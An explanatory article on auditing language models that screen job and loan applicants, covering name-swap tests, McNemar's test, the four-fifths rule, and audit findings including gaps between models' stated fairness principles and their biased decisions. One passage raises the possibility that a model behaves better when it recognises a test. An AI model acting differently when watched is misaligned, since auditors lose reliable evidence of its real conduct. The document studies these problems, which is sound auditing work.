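# Auditing Hiring and Lending Models When Their Stated Principles and Their Decisions Disagree

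## What does it mean for a model's principles and its decisions to disagree?

Employers use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to screen job applications, and researchers are testing the same models on credit decisions. Many countries prohibit employers and lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so a company, a regulator or an outside researcher may want to audit a model by giving it applications under controlled conditions and checking whether race or sex changes the result. The auditor can also ask the model whether an applicant's race should count. The usual answer is no, but sometimes race affects the model's decisions anyway, and the auditor has to work out what the conflict means and which evidence to trust.

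Karvonen and Marks (2025) print one case in full in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the resume of an IT specialist with about twenty years' experience, much of it military, and asked whether to interview this person for a mid-level job at Meta. They told the model that such jobs draw more than 200 applications for 20 interviews, and instructed it not to discriminate. The model said yes when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, with the pronouns she/her, and no when the candidate was named Todd Baker, with he/him. Both answers listed the military background and the resume's unpolished format as weaknesses. The model called Williams's skills transferable and passed over the format, but gave the same two weaknesses among its reasons for rejecting Baker. Neither answer mentioned race or sex.

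The prompt supplied the principle in this case, and Karvonen and Marks did not ask the model for its own. Models tend to express the same principle without being given it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) told Google's Gemma-3 to deny mortgages to Black applicants, and it refused, describing the goal as discriminatory.

One pair of decisions proves little, because many models answer the same input differently from one run to the next. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), models scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times each. In an average run, about 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists fell out of the top five, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding a name, or stating the applicant's sex, ethnicity or origin, had no statistically significant effect on either model's average scores or ranks, although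 that much variation could easily mask a small bias. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one surgeon's resume at 30 under a surname from India's protected castes and tribes and at 70 under another surname. Other pairs favored the protected-group surname, and surnames made no significant difference over the whole experiment.

A disagreement therefore counts only if it holds across many applications. Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the setting that produced the Williams and Baker verdicts, where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and for female candidates.

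### How employers and lenders use the models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to avoid answers they consider harmful. When the model decides on an applicant, it is still predicting text. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, Gemma-3 could answer only A, for approve, or B, for deny, and the letter with the higher internal score became the decision. The version of Gemma-3 without the further training approved every applicant regardless of credit score, probably because A is more common than B in the text it learned from.

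Most large employers already run an applicant tracking system, software that collects applications, builds a profile of each candidate and moves candidates from stage to stage. According to Roy and colleagues, a language model added to this system extracts skills and job histories from the resume, compares them with the qualifications the recruiter has approved, and returns a recommendation to shortlist or reject, a score, a checklist of qualifications or a ranking. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists resume summaries among the ways models are used in practice in personnel work, and a summary can influence a decision even when the model doesn't make it. Some employers let AI agents score and reject resumes before a person reads them, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

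Having a recruiter make the final decision is only a partial safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened resumes with help from simulated models that preferred one race. Even when that preference was moderate, participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time.

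Lenders have been slower to adopt language models. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, note that language models are not standard as stand-alone credit models and usually do worse than established statistical models on tables of figures. They are better suited to reading documents that a conventional model cannot use and turning them into inputs for it. Any bias in the reading may then carry over into the credit score. An audit in which a language model approves or denies mortgages by itself therefore tests a use that few lenders have adopted.

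### Four channels of evidence

An auditor has four sources of evidence about such a model. The first is its *stated principles*, meaning what it says about fairness when asked directly, apart from any case it has to decide. Gemma-3's refusal to discriminate on request is an example. Deliberate training strongly influences such statements. One of the principles Anthropic (2023) published is that a model should prefer the response that most respects "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". Fortune (2026) reported that the company has since moved away from simple rules, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, towards explaining to the model why it should act in certain ways. The resulting document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that it directly shapes the model's behaviour. An auditor would have to examine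 the model's scores to find out how far that influence extends to rating a particular resume out of 100.

Those scores, along with rankings and yes-or-no decisions, are the model's *task outputs*. The standard way to examine them is a name-swap test, in which the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a name signalling race or sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of resumes per model, with a Black-associated name on one resume in each pair and a White-associated name on the other, and compares how often each group gets a yes.

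A model's *stated reasons* are the explanation or written-out reasoning it gives for a particular decision, like the lists of strengths and weaknesses for Williams and Baker. These reasons can be unequal even when the decisions are the same, and an auditor who looked only at the decisions would not see the difference. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) opens with an example in which a system rejects two equally qualified candidates. One is told what is missing and invited to try again once the gap is closed, while the other gets a single dismissive sentence.

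Finally, a model has *internal representations*, the numerical states inside it while it processes a case. Researchers can read and alter these if they have access to the model's workings, for example when a developer publishes them. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns of numbers that distinguish Black from White and male from female applicants in open models, then set each pattern to a neutral midpoint while the models screened resumes. The gaps in interview rates shrank to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below one.

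### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Before comparing any of these channels, the auditor has to say what would count as unfair. American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without being justified by need. Lowering a score because the applicant's name sounds Black is disparate treatment. Marking down every gap in employment may lead a model to reject more women, who more often leave work to care for children. If the job does not require an unbroken career, that is disparate impact. Earlier work by Raghavan and colleagues on hiring software showed that leaving race and sex out of the input does not prevent disparate impact.

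The distinction is less clear in practice. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from resumes and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal patterns for race, which they had derived from a separate set of texts. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and acting on it, not just preferring certain colleges.

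The goal may be either equal treatment or equal outcomes. *Equal treatment* means that the same application gets the same decision whatever the applicant's race or sex, while *equal outcomes* means that the groups advance at the same rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that needs a certificate, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women hold it. A model that advances every certificate holder and nobody else treats the applicants equally, but it advances men at twice the rate of women. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to drop the certificate requirement or apply it differently to men and women.

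A name-swap test cannot reveal that kind of gap, because the auditor gives both groups the same qualifications. Equal approval rates also don't guarantee that the model treated each person equally. Across Tripathy and Buckmann's 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, Gemma-3 approved 27.27% of those with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Yet it approved only one application in 22 of the pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10, so the differences almost cancelled out in the overall rates.

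Finding that a model endorses fairness therefore means little until someone specifies which kind of fairness. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes a broad consensus that fairness matters but no universally accepted definition of it. Karvonen and Marks's prompts reflect different ideas of fairness. One instruction, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, requires strictly equal treatment and forbids discrimination either against historically disadvantaged groups or in their favour. Another addresses disparate impact. It tells the model that if an applicant lacks some requirement, it should check whether the job truly needs that requirement or whether it is an arbitrary filter that might exclude protected groups.

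A model could easily endorse both instructions and add that employers ought to help undo past exclusion. If it then prefers Williams to Baker on the same resume, it breaks equal treatment but may be acting on its view about past exclusion. The auditor could not fairly call it inconsistent based only on a general remark about fairness. The auditor needs to ask a narrower question, such as whether two identical resumes should get the same score whatever name they carry. If the model answers yes, a systematic gap in its scores contradicts that answer.

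Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put that narrow rule into the prompt. They had five models score Japanese resumes from 1 to 10 and found that the same resume got on average 0.16 points more under a woman's name than under a man's. Telling the models to ignore the name and sex and judge only skills, experience and achievements made no meaningful difference. The gap is small and would matter mainly for candidates close to a cut-off, but a different reading of fairness can't explain it, because the prompt specified which reading to use.

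The direction of a gap also matters. In an earlier audit, described in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, models favored resumes with White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and those with Black-associated names in 8.6%. Such a gap violates the principle of equal treatment, and it can't be justified as an attempt to correct past exclusion.

### Where the channels come apart

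In the most familiar kind of disagreement, a model states fair principles but makes skewed decisions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions that invite a stereotype. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. They then had it write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Forcing an unequal choice helps to expose a slight bias, but it makes the result a poor guide to how a model would score each applicant alone. The main round of tests also dates from the spring of 2024. The pattern appears outside hiring too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' declared values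 with their choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found only a weak match. Motivated by the same gap, *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests what models do on a user's behalf, whereas most older benchmarks grade what they say about a group.

A model's outputs can also be even while its internal representations are skewed. Gemma-3 approved mortgages at nearly identical rates for White and Black names, yet the average internal difference between the two groups grew through nearly all of the model's 48 processing layers. When Tripathy and Buckmann added a greatly magnified copy of that difference at the middle layers to White-named applications the model had approved, almost all the approvals turned into denials. Pushing Black-named applications towards the White pattern had far less effect.

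It is debatable whether a model's principles and decisions disagree when it associates something with an applicant's name but the association doesn't change its decision. The model has to process the name to read the application, and doing so doesn't breach equal treatment if the decision stays the same. The reason to care is that the association remains in the model, and a different prompt or later training might cause it to affect decisions.

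The remaining kind of disagreement is between a model's fair results in a test and its skewed results in use. Karvonen and Marks found that racial gaps almost vanished in simple tests that gave the models little beyond a candidate and an instruction not to discriminate. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

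The resumes were the same throughout, so a clean result in the simple test showed only how the model behaved with that prompt. The added detail may have changed the task, or a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and we can't tell from the gaps alone which explanation is right. Even the realistic prompts generally lacked a detailed job description, which any employer's system would include.

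## How does an auditor measure bias in a model's decisions?

The name-swap test began as a test of employers. Earlier studies had sent pairs of actors, one Black and one White, to apply for the same jobs in person, but no two actors differ only in race, and the actors knew what the study was about. Written applications avoid both problems. British researchers were already using them around 1970, and the best-known American version is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took resumes from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and changed the schools and past employers so that nobody's own resume went out. For most newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, they picked two stronger and two weaker resumes that suited the job. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker resume to receive Black-sounding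 names, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh. They sent out the resumes and waited for employers to get in touch.

Employers responded to 9.65% of the 2,435 resumes with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. The difference, 3.20 percentage points, is the *callback gap*. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the resumes can't account for the gap.

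Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment, sending 83,643 applications to 108 companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent most jobs eight applications, half with Black names and half with White names. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

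An employer who received the same resume twice under different names would probably notice, so both teams varied the resumes and relied on randomisation to even out the differences. A model normally keeps no memory between requests, so an auditor can submit exactly the same resume under both names. The auditor collects job postings and resumes, chooses names that signal race or sex, writes one fixed prompt, and records the model's decision on each version. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to zero so that it would always give its most probable answer. However, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), who swapped names in hiring, lending and medical triage for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that two of the services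 they used still introduced some randomness at that setting.

### Counting the pairs

Each pair can end in four ways: the model advances both applicants, neither, only the White-named one or only the Black-named one. Pairs in which both get the same decision add equally to the two groups' rates, so they cancel out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. If n is the number of pairs, b the number in which only the White-named applicant advances and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, then

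callback gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports b = 953 and c = 443 out of 24,024 pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The gap is 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

The auditor then needs to know whether chance could have produced the imbalance. *McNemar's test* answers this using only the 1,396 pairs whose two members got different decisions. If the model favoured neither group, each of these split pairs would be like a coin toss. We would expect about 698 to go each way, with a standard deviation of about 19, and 953 is far outside that range. The test turns this comparison into a single number:

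χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects for the small error from approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. If the model had no bias, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and 10.83 about one time in 1,000, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance.

McNemar's test measures whether changed decisions favor one group, not how often a new name changes the decision. In the same audit, GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, decided differently within 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but 1,382 favored one group and 1,421 the other, so the statistic is only 0.5. The model may be sensitive to small changes in the text, regardless of what they signal. An auditor could test this by swapping one White man's name for another and counting how many decisions change. Vohra and Ravikiran used a related control in their ranking tests,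 giving all the candidates in a group names of the same race and sex to see how often their method raised a false alarm.

An average gap near zero can also hide opposite biases that cancel out. The companies Kline and colleagues tested contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate overall, but some favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between the sexes had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. A model that screens applicants for many kinds of job could likewise favour men for warehouse work, for example, and women for clerical work. The auditor would detect this only by calculating the gap separately for each kind of job.

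### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* compares the same selection rates by division:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule's legal future is doubtful. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines containing the rule are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since dropped its references to them.

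The same callback gap can pass or fail this rule depending on how selective the screening is. The last two rows below are invented, and the others come from the experiments above.

| Who made the decisions | White-named applicants advanced | Black-named applicants advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 | 0.67 |
| 108 large US companies | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
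| GPT-3.5-turbo | about 92% | about 90% | 2.12 | 0.98 |
| A lenient screener | 57.0% | 54.9% | 2.12 | 0.96 |
| A selective screener | 8.00% | 5.88% | 2.12 | 0.74 |

The rule effectively allows a gap of up to one fifth of the leading group's rate. That is 11.4 points for the lenient screener but only 1.6 for the selective one, which therefore fails. This is somewhat reasonable, because when a model advances only 8% of applicants, a two-point drop cuts an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

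GPT-3.5-turbo easily passes a test that compares acceptance rates because it accepted 91% of all applicants. But it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than White-named ones. The disparity can therefore seem trivial or substantial, depending on whether the auditor compares acceptances or rejections. A report that gives both groups' selection rates lets readers calculate either comparison.

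Unlike McNemar's test, the ratio does not account for chance. Suppose an employer advances five of 25 White applicants and three of 25 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.60, which fails the 0.8 threshold, but advancing one more Black applicant would raise it to 0.80, which passes. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of fairness in hiring software and reports that 75% of the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary. It also notes a lack of empirical evidence that 0.8 identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9. An auditor can calculate a margin of error for the ratio, but the threshold remains a convention.

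### Invented pairs and real applicants

An auditor can apply either measure to invented resumes or to an employer's real applicants, and this choice matters more than the choice of formula. A name swap changes only the name on a resume, so a systematic gap must come from the name. Such a gap is good evidence of disparate treatment, provided the model is reacting to the race or sex that the name signals.

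A name swap misses gaps caused by other parts of the resume, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race or the certificate in the earlier example. Selection rates among real applicants include these gaps. In the certificate example, women advance at half the men's rate, so the impact ratio is 0.50.

However, real selection rates don't show what causes a gap between groups. A low ratio might reflect bias, a proxy for race or a real difference in qualifications. A ratio near 1 can also hide bias. Suppose a model would advance 40% of an employer's Black applicants and 36% of its White applicants on qualifications alone, but it also penalises Black-sounding names, which lowers the Black applicants' rate by four percentage points. Both groups then advance at 36%, and the ratio is 1.00. Swapping the names on the same applications would reveal the penalty.

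The result of a name swap also depends on which resumes the auditor chooses. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the racial gap in callbacks was 2.3 percentage points among the weaker resumes and 4.1 among the stronger ones, because a better resume helped White-named applicants much more than Black-named applicants. If a model answers only yes or no, the name can change the decision only when the application is close enough to the borderline, so an auditor who tests only excellent or hopeless candidates may find no gap even in a biased model. Kline and colleagues add that such tests can miss bias later in the hiring process or among applicants with qualifications outside the range tested.

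### How much evidence is enough?

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and often they aren't. The 24,024 pairs in the worked example came from 6,006 job postings, with four pairs for each. If something in a posting makes the model favour White names, it may do so in all four pairs. If the four results had always been identical, the audit would in effect have contained only 6,006 observations, and the margin of error would have been twice as wide.

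Pairs from the same posting may not be independent, so the usual remedy is to treat each posting as a cluster. The researchers drew 6,006 postings at random from their set, allowing repeats, kept each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results, which was 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. Treating every pair as independent gives practically the same range. Clustering could matter more when an audit reuses a few resumes many times. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models but had only 12 basic profiles for each field. This limits how far their results apply to other applicants, as they caution, and sending the same profiles again would not help.

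Testing more models or groups raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, an auditor who tests 14 unbiased models has about an even chance of wrongly flagging at least one, if the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of 0.37 points in favour of Black names had a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no bias) of 0.041, which is below the usual threshold but above the corrected one.

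Bonferroni is strict, so it makes real biases easier to miss. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that figure, the third with three times it, and so on. The largest p-value within its limit counts as a finding, along with all the smaller ones. Vohra and Ravikiran applied this method to 36 planned comparisons, and none counted as a finding. Kline and colleagues used a related method to conclude that 23 of 108 individual companies discriminated against Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

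An audit that finds no gap may have been too small to detect one. The standard error of the callback gap, a measure of its uncertainty, is roughly √(b + c) / n, or 0.16 points in the worked example. As a rule of thumb, an audit has a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap 2.8 times its standard error, so the smallest detectable gap for GPT-3.5-turbo was about 0.4 points. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportion of split decisions, it would have been about 2.1 points, barely small enough to detect the real gap. An audit with 200 pairs would probably have missed it.

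To support a claim that a model is fair, an auditor can decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then test whether the data rule out a gap that large. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for models that ranked four candidates at a time. They set the threshold at 0.067 rank positions, the largest penalty reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, after collecting extra data, they could rule out any penalty for Black-named candidates above 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, their tests could not detect effects smaller than 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067. An auditor can also plant a disparity of known size in the data to check whether the audit detects it.

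### Names as a signal of race

This test depends on the name conveying race and little else. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names that were much more common in one racial group than the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name and dropped those that people didn't readily link to the expected race. For example, Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many people didn't perceive them that way. Even with well-chosen names, the result applies to people with distinctive names, and many Black applicants don't have one.

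Names can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rate for a name and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in company response rates among names of the same race and sex. These checks suggest that employers were reacting mainly to race, but a language model may interpret the same names differently. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test could not separate race from class, and that they did not measure how well each model detected the signal in a name. A small gap might therefore mean either that a model treats the groups alike or that it didn't infer the applicant's race.

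An auditor could signal an applicant's race more strongly by stating it outright or by listing membership in a Black professional association. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered using such affiliations but decided against it because they thought these might convey more about an applicant than race.

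## What have audits of resume screening found?

The best-known early audit of language models in hiring found that the models favored White-associated names in 85.1% of tests. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran it in 2024 on three models that score how closely a resume matches a job description. They added 80 names signalling Black and White men and women to anonymous resumes and used real job descriptions from nine occupations, producing about 9 million scores.

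That figure counts the tests with a statistically significant preference, but a statistically significant preference can be small. Wilson and colleagues, a team that includes both researchers, later used the same data to calculate impact ratios for shortlists of 50. For one of the models, GritLM, the ratio between Black and White men averaged 0.763, or about 28 men from one group and 22 from the other. The ratio ranged from 0.042 to 1 and fell below 0.8 in 55% of the screening scenarios.

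Other early audits found different patterns. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had chat models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score more than 360,000 randomised resumes. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. These effects could cancel out in an average over both sexes.

Gaebler, Goel, Huq and Tambe (2024) had models rate applications for teaching jobs, and later researchers describe the result in incompatible ways. Webster (2025) says in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that the study found moderate but robust bias, while Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* as evidence that race and sex made no significant difference.

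These audits tested different models on different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether bias has changed over time. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on old and new models.

### A reversal after GPT-3.5

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the June 2026 audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan used in the worked example above, tested 14 models from eight developers on 6,007 entry-level American job postings. It sampled the postings to resemble the companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment. The table shows gaps in percentage points. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. Parentheses mark gaps that are not significant at the 5% level.

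| Model | Released | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
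| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, and seven of those nine results remained significant after Bonferroni correction. The other four models showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women.

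Most of these gaps are small. Even Llama-3.1-8B, with the largest racial gap, has an impact ratio of about 0.93. Only Claude 3 Haiku would fail the four-fifths rule, because it advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

The researchers suggest that the cause is post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. They propose that GPT-3.5 reproduced the bias in its source texts, that developers then overcorrected, and that newer methods are bringing models closer to neutral. The gaps for OpenAI's three commercial models (+2.12, −0.61 and −0.14) are consistent with this explanation, but some other models' gaps are not. GLM-5.1 is the newest model in the audit but has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and the two Llama models came out a few months apart but differ by almost three points.

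Nobody tested the explanation directly by auditing the same model before and after post-training. As indirect support, the researchers report that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women, as one might expect if the same training caused both preferences. But this pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, and roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

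GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model from 2023, so the audit can't establish that models of that period generally favoured White applicants. It does show that a range of later models from different developers lack GPT-3.5-turbo's bias.

The test was quite artificial. The models saw the company, job title, location and date of each posting, but no description of the work. They had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. An employer might well leave it on, and in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings reasoning was enough to remove a gap. The paper also doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the sex test, when both used the same prompt and type of applicant.

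### What names leave out

Many employers remove names before screening. This would prevent the bias that a name-swap test measures, but a model could still infer an applicant's background from the rest of the resume.

For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a resume without a name for each of 100 real job descriptions. They made 40 versions of each resume, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to represent Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. For instance, one version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, and another Malay and volunteering at a mosque. All 18 models tested could infer ethnicity and sex from these details with high accuracy. Language alone was almost enough to identify ethnicity, while activities and hobbies suggested sex.

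The researchers then had the models compare each version with the original resume, which had none of the added details. Versions suggesting a Chinese man did best on average, and those suggesting Indian applicants did worst. When the models instead scored each resume separately, Malay women ranked lowest. The differences were moderate. In the direct comparisons, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

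Some of this may not be ethnic bias. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but a screener could still reasonably value Mandarin in a country where about three quarters of the population is Chinese. They also deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real resumes would usually give weaker signals. Still, the groups ranked in a similar order across models and types of job, with two minorities at the bottom. The preference for Black names in American tests therefore doesn't mean models favour minorities everywhere.

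Anzenberg and colleagues found racial gaps in how models scored real applicants after names and contact details were removed. They had nine general-purpose models score about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, and counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. These ratios compare the groups with the lowest and highest selection rates, which are not necessarily Black and White applicants. GPT-4o, for example, selected 59.3% of Native American and 76.6% of Asian candidates, a ratio of 0.77. Its rates for Black and White candidates were 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96.

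Because the applicants were real, differences in their qualifications could explain some of these gaps. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that its model was more accurate and more even across groups, with a lowest racial ratio of 0.957.

The wording of the job posting matters too. In *Linguistic Triggers*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. The researchers stated the candidate's race or sex outright. Some postings stressed equal opportunity, while others asked for things like "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite employers has linked to exclusion by race and class.

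| Candidate | Inclusive posting | "Cultural fit" posting |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |

White candidates had the lowest score with both kinds of posting. Black candidates led them by 1.29 points with the inclusive wording and by 0.09 with the "cultural fit" wording, so an auditor who used only one kind of posting could have reported either a large gap or almost none. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the drop from the first column to the second as a penalty for non-White candidates, whose scores fell most, but the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given them.

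The results for sex were similar but weaker. Women scored 7.53 for jobs advertised in cooperative language and 6.72 for those advertised in competitive language, while men's scores differed by only 0.26 between the two. Even for the competitive postings, women scored just 0.13 points lower than men. All six models were small enough to run on consumer hardware and were recommending jobs to candidates, not screening applicants, so larger models used for screening may behave differently.

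Models can also favour applicants because of who or what wrote the resume, a factor unrelated to race or sex. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models were widely used. They had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each resume, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original. They measured *self-preference* as the percentage of choices for the model's own text minus the percentage for the alternative. After they adjusted for writing quality, GPT-4o's self-preference was above 80%, meaning that it chose its own version in more than 90 of every 100 pairs.

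The preference was less consistent when the alternative came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own summaries over those of Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. However, the models compared only the summaries, and an employer's system would normally read the whole resume.

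Self-preference isn't in itself discrimination by race or sex, but it could have a disparate impact if some groups use these writing tools less than others, which Xu and colleagues didn't measure. A name-swap test can't detect the problem because both resumes in a pair have the same author.

### Can an unbiased screener be incompetent?

A program that gave every applicant 80 out of 100 would pass any name-swap test but be useless for hiring. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality." He submitted three invented resumes under 18 names to free versions of eight AI services and found something close to it in the fast version of Grok. For the finance and human-resources resumes, Grok's average score was the same for every racial and gender group as it was with the name removed.

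He then had the models score each resume for jobs it didn't suit. For a job as a human-resources manager, Grok gave 92 to the candidate with human-resources experience, 92 to a call-centre manager and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave the same candidates 83, 61 and 24. Grok's even treatment of names is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The test used mid-2025 models and only three resumes, so it is more useful as a warning to auditors than as a guide to any current product.

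Roy and colleagues found a related problem in newer models, which could shortlist candidates who lacked required qualifications. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a resume with all the required qualifications, then removed up to three of them. MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three were missing, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. A test that swapped names and compared only the yes-or-no decisions for that job could easily have found no gap, because the model accepted even unqualified candidates. When the researchers asked for a checklist instead, MiniMax-M3 identified 26% of the missing requirements and DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 87%.

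When comparing two candidates directly, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger resume less than half the time if it came first in the prompt. In those cases, the order of the resumes affected their choice more than the qualifications did.

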